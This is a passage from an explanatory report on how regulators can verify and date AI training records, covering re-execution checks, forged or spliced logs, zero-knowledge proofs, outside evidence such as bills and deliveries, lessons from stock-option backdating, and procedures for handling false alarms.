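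The most sensitive part of the recording program runs in an obfuscated virtual machine, software deliberately scrambled to stop anyone from understanding or altering it. The scheme depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that a dishonest developer cannot imitate this software, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the chain. But the developer owns the computers and can study the program for months. The assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but it seems too weak to rely on when the developer is a company facing a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover, and weaker still when it is a rival state. Liu and Sharma also describe a stricter version that proves the recorder's correctness cryptographically, but they chose the scrambled one for speed. A regulator could depend less on the software by using the chain to look up some updates and repeating them on its own chips.

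### Why honest re-runs differ

Even without tampering, two computers that start from the same weights and use the same data can finish with slightly different results, because chips round numbers after each operation and the order of operations affects the rounding. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, since the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

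Training involves very long sums. Different chips split these sums among their processors differently, and even the same chip may add the terms in a different order when a run is repeated, which can slightly change the rounded result. Each step starts with the weights from the previous one, so these small differences can accumulate. A verifier may therefore need to allow larger differences when repeating long segments than short ones.

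The tolerance also gives a forger room for error. In SciCheck's tests with pictures of cats and dogs, it varied from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on how much the verifier's own repetitions had differed. One forged segment, with 35 genuine steps followed by 15 invented ones, had an error of 0.58 and passed because the tolerance happened to be 0.65.

*OVIG* tested the targeted attack on a 4-billion-parameter language model. When the verifier measured the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, the attack never succeeded with segments of one step, but it succeeded in 31 per cent of cases with segments of 400 steps and in every case with 2,000. It never succeeded against *OVIG*'s own check, which compares gradients. Gradients reveal some deviations that are faint in the weights, because training software often scales or caps a change before applying it. The check also compares the whole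 range of differences, whereas a single distance could hide a large change to a few numbers.

To measure how much honest results vary, *OVIG* repeats a short early part of the training on ten types of graphics chip from Nvidia and AMD. It then sets the limits at three times the observed level. Without this margin, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps in the main tests. At that rate, if a regulator checked 68 segments and the errors were independent, an honest developer would fail at least one check in about a quarter of audits. The threefold margin is therefore sensible, although it also gives a forger more room.

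The alternative is to make the results identical, so that the tolerance can be zero and the verifier only has to compare hashes. Verde, a protocol published in 2025 by researchers connected with the company Gensyn, uses software that makes every type of chip do the arithmetic in the same order. If two parties still disagree about a computation, a referee finds the first operation where they diverge and repeats only that one. Another approach doesn't fix the order but records the trainer's rounding decisions, which the verifier copies. According to *OVIG*, that approach needs 4.75 times as much extra computation as its own method and more than 1,100 times as much storage, at least when a provider is fine-tuning a small part of a model.

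If the verifier has the same chips as the developer, exact repetition takes much less extra computing time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that selecting software routines with a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Exact repetition is harder when a model is so large that several chips share the work of each layer and constantly combine their results. In that case, the existing settings for exact repetition reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software. This seems a better use of effort than setting ever finer tolerances, because an exact match leaves no discrepancy to dispute.

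### Records joined from different runs

Re-execution tests one segment at a time, so a developer could pass with a log assembled from several genuine runs. Each segment would pass because somebody did carry out the training in it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as described, would let a scientist commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another.

Part of the remedy takes almost no computation. The verifier checks that the hash of the weights at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the last hash is that of the finished model. For the 60-day run, this takes 1,440 comparisons of short strings. *OVIG* builds this rule into its records by using each saved state as both the end of one segment and the start of the next. The chain in *Training Witnesses* applies the same rule to every update.

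A forger can join two training runs and still pass the hash check by placing the join inside a segment. The forger claims that one hour of training led from the last checkpoint of the first run to a checkpoint of the second. The hashes match at both ends of the segment, and only that hour is false, so random sampling will probably miss it.

The join should still be detectable, because separate runs end with very different weights. Fang and colleagues trained the same small model repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The finished models were about 71 units apart on average, while a single model's weights were only about 55 units from zero. An ordinary hour of training late in a run would not move a model that far. The verifier can therefore measure how far the weights move in every segment, which takes one subtraction per weight and no training, and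 rerun any segment with an unusual jump. It should still run its random checks, because a forger can plant large but honest updates as decoys.

To avoid a jump, the forger could spread the transition over many segments. But if it invents 144 of the 1,440 segments, a verifier that checks 21 at random has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The two checks work well together because spreading the transition over more segments makes a jump harder to detect but an invented segment easier to find.

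Measuring every movement requires access to all the checkpoints, so the developer would have to keep them until the verifier has finished, or calculate the distances on equipment that the verifier trusts. A join between two versions of the same model is also harder to spot, because their weights may still be close. If the data order depends on fresh random values, the memory test might identify the older version. Otherwise, the verifier has to rely on repeating enough segments.

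### Re-execution or zero-knowledge proofs?

To repeat a segment, the verifier needs the weights, data and code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep them hidden, and the verifier would need no training chips.

The drawback is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which needs about 250 seconds on an A100 chip to prove one step of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one chip would take about eight years to prove a million steps, even though this kind of fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added weights. For complete training, they cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would require roughly 500,000 times as much work as the training itself. At that ratio, a proof for the €42 million run would cost about €21 trillion.

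Existing proof systems also use a simplified arithmetic of exact whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model first and then proves a slightly different computation from the one its chips performed. This may not matter to a customer who wants to know which model answered a question, but it matters more to a verifier that wants evidence of particular work on particular chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a compromise between proofs and re-execution. During training, the developer commits to selected intermediate results at every step. When the verifier challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and feeds the results into a program that produces a proof. The program confirms that the results match the earlier commitments, then checks a random sample of the arithmetic, including the chips' rounding, without repeating the training.

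The preparations would add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from making the computation exactly repeatable. The range was not measured, and it excludes the cost of producing the proofs. The design would need an extension to cover models that use only some of their weights for each token.

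Neither re-execution nor zero-knowledge proofs replace the timestamp. For a domestic regulator, re-execution appears to be the better choice for now, because the regulator can protect trade secrets by law and by doing the work on isolated computers inside the developer's building. Rival states have far more reason to want zero-knowledge proofs, but the overhead is still too high. Until it falls, they would need a small cluster that both sides have secured, which Baker and colleagues list among the things still to build.

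### The distance to frontier scale

These methods were tested at a much smaller scale than that of a large training run. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,384 H100 chips. The largest run in Training Witnesses used two chips to train a model about 200 times smaller. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead over 100 million tokens, while the 60-day run would use 25 trillion. SciCheck's networks were about 800,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1. OVIG started with a larger model but mostly trained a single part of it, which was about 16,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1.

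The methods may still work despite these gaps. Liu and Sharma's overhead was lowest when several chips shared a model, because the recorder could work while the chips waited for each other, and chips in large runs wait a lot. But a cluster of 16,000 chips suffers faults every few hours, and engineers replace hardware and change settings during the run. A verifier would have to reproduce the effects of these faults and changes exactly, or calibrate a tolerance for them. None of the three systems has been tested under those conditions.

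Computation for a first trial would be cheap, since repeating one ten-minute window of the 60-day run takes about 2,400 chip-hours, or roughly €4,800. It is harder to obtain a cluster with enough memory for the model and its training state, the developer's exact software, and engineers who can get both to work. A regulator could ask a willing developer to supply these for a single window, perhaps on the developer's own chips under supervision, to find out how closely an honest run of that size can be reproduced.

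## Dating a record when proof is missing or does not match

Re-execution works only if the developer has kept its files and committed to them on time. If it has not, the verifier has to work out the date from other evidence. The table lists five problems a regulator is likely to meet and the next question to ask for each.

| Problem | Innocent explanation | Culpable explanation | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
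| No commitment | The developer overlooked the rule, or a script failed unnoticed | The log did not exist at the time | Who outside the company has the earliest trace of the run? |
| Late commitment | A network fault, or nobody on duty at the weekend | The developer needed time to change the log | Do the network operator's records show a fault at that time? |
| File does not match its hash | A damaged disk, or new software that formats numbers differently | Someone edited the file | Which entries differ? |
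| Gap in the log | The logging server crashed or ran out of space | The developer removed entries about undeclared work | How much computation would fit into the gap? |
| Two clocks disagree | Time zones, drift or a delayed message | Someone reset a clock | Is the difference constant, growing or sudden? |

When a hash does not match, seeing which entries changed can help the verifier distinguish an accident from a deliberate edit. If the developer has kept the intermediate hashes of its Merkle tree, the verifier can recompute them from the file and follow the mismatches down from the root to the altered entries. Finding one altered entry among a million takes about 20 steps. A change of format alters nearly every entry, and a failing disk usually alters a few neighbouring ones. A forger is more likely to have changed dates or chip counts.

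If a single bit in an entry has flipped, the verifier can recover the original by flipping each bit in turn and hashing each result until one matches the committed hash. A 200-byte entry has 1,600 bits, so a laptop can test every version in well under a second.

Developers may blame random memory errors more often than is plausible. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of how often these errors occur. One found up to about 1 error per billion device-hours, and the other found up to about 30. If each chip counts as one device, the 16.8 million chip-hours in the June filing would produce about half an error at the higher rate, so a developer that reports a dozen needs another explanation.

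When records are missing for a period, the verifier can calculate the most computation that the developer could have hidden in it. In three days, 12,000 chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take a declared run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the EU threshold. The verifier can narrow the range with the step counter. If a step normally takes ten seconds, the counter should advance by about 26,000 in three days. If it advanced by only 13,000, the chips spent half that time idle or on something else.

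The pattern of a clock difference can also suggest its cause. A constant difference of exactly one hour suggests a time-zone setting, and one that grows by a few seconds a day suggests drift. A clock that jumps back sixty days and later returns to the correct time is much harder to explain innocently.

### Bills, deliveries and software versions

If the developer made no commitment, the best evidence is usually a record someone else made for another purpose. Electricity suppliers, for example, measure consumption to charge for it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations. They warn that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

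A monthly electricity bill can date heavy use to the month, and hourly meter readings can date it to the hour. At 10 megawatts, the cluster in the June filing would use 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in a thirty-day month. If it had been idling at 2 megawatts since 14 March, the April bill would show about 1.4 million. A bill for 7.2 million would show only that the chips were busy in April. The bill could also be misleading if several customers share a meter or the site generates its own power. Wasil and colleagues mention that a developer could put its data centre inside a power plant to avoid this kind of monitoring.

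Cloud bills are often more precise because they can list the chips a customer rented and the rental hours. However, customers may pay for reserved chips that stand idle, and a developer could rent chips through another company in its group. The verifier should get the bill from the cloud company rather than the developer, though even that copy is less independent if the cloud company has invested in the developer.

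Delivery records set the earliest date a run could have started on the delivered chips at that site. If the chips arrived on 20 February, the developer cannot have started a run on them there on 4 January. The carrier's receipt may be accurate to the day, and serial numbers can link it to the chips in the log. But the developer may have started the run on older chips and moved it when the new ones arrived. Customs records have similar gaps because, as Wasil and colleagues note, a country could use older chips or make its own.

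Payments give less precise dates, because a company may settle an invoice weeks after the work. They are more useful for finding purchases that the developer left out. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up and asking data-centre suppliers for their own documents. A developer can forge its accounts or buy through a shell company, but then more people have to keep the secret.

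The software versions listed in a log sometimes show that an entry was backdated. If an entry for 10 January lists a version released on 3 March, someone probably wrote or changed the entry on or after 3 March, though the release date doesn't show how much later. The mismatch may also be innocent, because engineers sometimes use a version before its public release, and a program that exports an old log may add its own version number to the file. The verifier should ask for the original file and the installation records to check. If all the versions are consistent with January, that is only weak evidence that the log is genuine, because a careful forger would install software that was available in January.

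### Evidence in the finished model

A model's knowledge of recent events can also contradict a log. If the model can describe an unexpected event of 2 April without internet access, some of its training happened after that event. This would not contradict a March end date for the main run in the June filing, because the developer fine-tuned the model until 28 May. The verifier would have to test the checkpoint from 14 March instead.

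Football scores make better questions than scheduled events, because a model can guess that an election took place. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each score, it has a one-in-100,000 chance of guessing all five of a set. With enough questions, the verifier might date the latest training data to within a few days, but training could have continued long after that. A model's failure to answer questions about recent events is only weak evidence that it was trained before them, since developers often train on data they collected months earlier.

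The order in which a model saw its data leaves a fainter trace. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the same effect as the memory test for checkpoints, but apply it to the finished model. Their test has three steps:

1. Take a random sample of examples from the training record, with their positions in the run.
2. Measure how probable the model considers the text of each example.
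3. Calculate the correlation between these probabilities and the positions.

If the developer shuffled the data at random and the model did not come from this run, the correlation should be close to zero. For models that did come from the run, it was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Even a correlation this small is very strong evidence when measured over as many as a million sequences of 64 tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance (the p-value) was at most about one in 100 million. Using a second, independent model to correct for some texts being easier to predict cuts the number of queries needed roughly tenfold.

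The trace also remains detectable after a lot of further training. The test still gave a p-value below one in 10,000 for a model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens since the part of the run under test, though this took 256 million tokens of queries. The test largely failed to detect the trace in three small fine-tuned models, but those models had become much worse at predicting text.

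The test also contradicted a published record. According to its documentation, the open model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed. But the test found a correlation between the model and the order of the original dataset, which includes duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60, so the documentation is almost certainly wrong.

The test's main limit for dating is that it detects the order of the data, not the calendar date. If random beacon values set that order, a match gives an earliest date, even if the developer has deleted every checkpoint. The developer still needs a receipt to prove that it finished by March.

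The test is also easy to fool if the developer supplies the order after training. The developer could sort its data by how well the finished model predicts each example, call this the training order, and get a high correlation. The verifier therefore needs an order that the developer committed to earlier or that a beacon determined. Developers may be reluctant to hand over their data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues propose disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

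### Interviews and whistleblowers

One or two administrators may be able to falsify a log, but many more people will know whether a training run was still going in a given month. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Technicians, suppliers and finance staff might also know.

Interviewers should question witnesses separately and ask about checkable events, such as which fault stopped the run or who was on duty when it finished. People often forget an exact date but remember that something happened just before a holiday. A message or a travel booking can then narrow the date to a single day. Honest accounts normally differ in small ways, so identical wording may be a sign of coaching.

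Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of a declaration about their own work and asking whether those parts are correct. An employer might watch its staff or block their messages, so the relevant employees would all make short visits to a building controlled by the verifier. If every visit lasted the same length of time, the employer could not tell who had reported something. The two sides would agree in advance on what the interviewers may ask, to protect trade secrets.

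A small, loyal group could still lie successfully, and the number of potential witnesses may shrink as AI systems do more of the engineering. Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting sanctions. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million. Rewards of that size could also tempt people to make false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation.

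### Late filers and stock options

Some of the best statistics on backdating come from share options granted to executives of American companies. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If a company dates the grant to an earlier day when the price was lower, the option is worth more. Until 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant. Since then, they have had two business days.

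Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, tested for backdating by comparing share prices around grants before and after the new filing deadline took effect. Before the deadline, large companies' shares fell by an average of 5.6 per cent in the thirty trading days up to a grant and rose by 3.7 per cent in the thirty days after it, compared with what general market movements would predict. Afterwards, both figures were about 1 per cent. This suggests backdating, because a filing deadline should not have changed the pattern if executives had been good at predicting prices.

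The pattern disappeared for grants that executives reported within one day, and it tended to grow stronger with longer delays. Executives reported about 21 per cent of the grants after the two-day deadline. Heron and Lie accept that some executives may have procrastinated or learned of the grant late.

For Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, the question was how common the practice had been. They examined 39,888 grants by 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005, and compared each share's return in the twenty trading days after the grant with its return in the twenty days before. Without manipulation, the later return should be the worse one about half the time. If companies manipulate a share p of grants, and the later return is better in all of those, then the share q with a worse later return is half of what remains:

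q = (1 − p) / 2, so p = 1 − 2q

For example, if the later return is worse in 38.5 per cent of cases, companies manipulated about 23 per cent of the grants. The table covers grants made at the market price, but excludes those made on the same date every year because a company cannot easily choose a convenient date for them.

| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 13,828 | 23.0% |
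| After the rule, filed on time | 5,002 | 7.0% |
| After the rule, filed late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

The estimate is 10.0 per cent for all grants after the rule. The method also picks up other tricks, such as granting options just before good news. These seem to have been rare, because the estimate is only 0.3 per cent for grants filed within one day, which left hardly any time to backdate. Errors in the recorded dates probably make the estimates too low.

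A short filing deadline should also help with training records, because it leaves less time to choose a convenient date. Lateness is a good reason to look more closely, but it does not prove fraud, since about four in five of the grants filed late appear to have been honest. A regulator that checked only late filings would also miss a lot of manipulation. The percentages in the table imply about 350 manipulated grants among those filed on time and about 300 among those filed late.

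The statistical method is much harder to apply to training runs, which have no independent public record comparable to daily share prices. The method also needs thousands of cases, and it estimates how many grants companies manipulated without identifying which ones. A regulator could check whether developers' declared end dates cluster just before a new rule takes effect, but with a few dozen large runs a year, a small cluster could easily be due to chance.

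### False alarms

Fraud may be far rarer among training records than it was among option grants. If so, a failed test is weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose a regulator challenges a million records in a year and only one is false. The test has a 90 per cent chance of catching that record, but one honest record in 100,000 fails by accident, so about ten honest records would also fail.

Among the million records, the regulator can expect 0.9 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of alarms are real. The test is very accurate, but there are so many genuine records that the few false alarms they trigger outnumber the real ones. If every alarm led to an automatic fine, the regulator would issue about eleven fines over genuine records for each fine over a false record. If 1,000 of the million records were false, 99 per cent of the alarms would be real.

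A repeat test helps if it avoids the original fault. If failures are independent, an honest record has only a one-in-100,000 chance of failing again, and almost every alarm that remains is real. But a damaged file or a software bug will cause the same failure each time. If half of the ten false alarms have such a lasting cause, five will remain after the repeat, against 0.81 real ones, and the share of real alarms rises only to about 14 per cent. The verifier should therefore repeat the test with another copy of the file and on different machines.

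Several alarms from one developer are more serious than one. A developer with 10,000 honest records a year would expect one accidental failure every ten years, and the chance of three or more in a single year is about one in 6,500. The verifier still has to rule out a common cause, such as a bad disk.

Cankaya warns that the checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a developer knows it can pass off anomalies as malfunctions. Cankaya also warns that an international agreement will soon collapse if a state treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. A single failed test should therefore lead to an investigation, and large fines should wait for further evidence.

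### From repeat test to site visit

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on how an investigation will escalate. Baker and colleagues would start with requests for clarification, and point to the permanent commissions in which parties to arms-control treaties discuss ambiguous findings. For a disputed date, the procedure could run as follows:

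1. The verifier orders the developer to stop deleting related files, then repeats the test on a second copy with different equipment.
2. The developer explains the failure in writing and opens the neighbouring records, the storage system's own logs and any earlier versions of the file. Meanwhile, the verifier obtains bills and delivery records from other companies.
3. The verifier checks more segments from the same period and interviews the staff who worked on the run.
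4. Inspectors visit the site to examine the disks, clocks and chips, and read the developer's code if automated checks have not settled the matter.
5. The verifier publishes its decision and reasons, without trade secrets, and the developer can appeal.

The order to keep files has to come first, because a dishonest developer could use the clarification period to destroy evidence. Each step also needs a deadline. The later steps reveal more of the developer's secrets, so the verifier should take them only if the earlier ones do not explain the problem. An honest developer has a reason to keep good records, since a careless one will face more of these investigations.

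In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that a developer switch off its computing clusters during the investigation. A shutdown makes sense if a dangerous run may still be under way, but it would rarely help to date a finished run. At €2 per chip-hour, it would cost a developer with 10,000 chips €480,000 a day.

Cankaya wants the procedure to end reliably in a finding of either technical error or malice. This may not always be possible, because a fire can destroy the only copy of an honest log, and a forger can claim the same happened to a false one. The regulator needs a third possible finding, "unexplained", which could lead to more frequent audits without an accusation of fraud. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a developer can't build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones. It seems fairer to reserve these for repeated failures,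 since most single alarms in the example above were false.

### Should a failed or refused challenge count as a breach?

Some argue that a refusal to produce evidence should count as a breach, because otherwise a dishonest developer will refuse whenever the evidence would prove its guilt. The regulator cannot prove what is in a file it has never seen, and only the developer can produce it. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that an uncooperative state has broken the underlying rule. The same argument applies to a developer that "loses" a file just after learning that the verifier has selected it.

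A developer can refuse or fail a challenge for honest reasons. A request might cover a customer's medical data or expose the model's weights to theft, and a hostile government could use challenges to collect trade secrets. A developer can also fail because of faults it did not cause. If regulators treated every refusal or failure as proof of backdating, they would wrongly convict developers over the false alarms in the example.

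Baker and colleagues mention the option of defining a refusal as a procedural violation, which the regulator could punish without having to claim that the date was false. The penalty has to be at least as large as the one for the suspected breach, or a guilty developer will refuse and pay the smaller fine. The developer should be able to contest the scope of a request before an independent judge while the files stay sealed, and it should face the penalty if it loses and still refuses.

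A failed challenge deserves different treatment, because the developer has cooperated. The failure should start an investigation but not count as a breach in itself. If the developer cannot produce a file that the law required it to keep, the regulator can penalise it for the missing file without deciding whether the date was false. If the developer deleted the file after being ordered to preserve it, the regulator could also presume that the date was false, but should still let the developer prove the true date with evidence from others.
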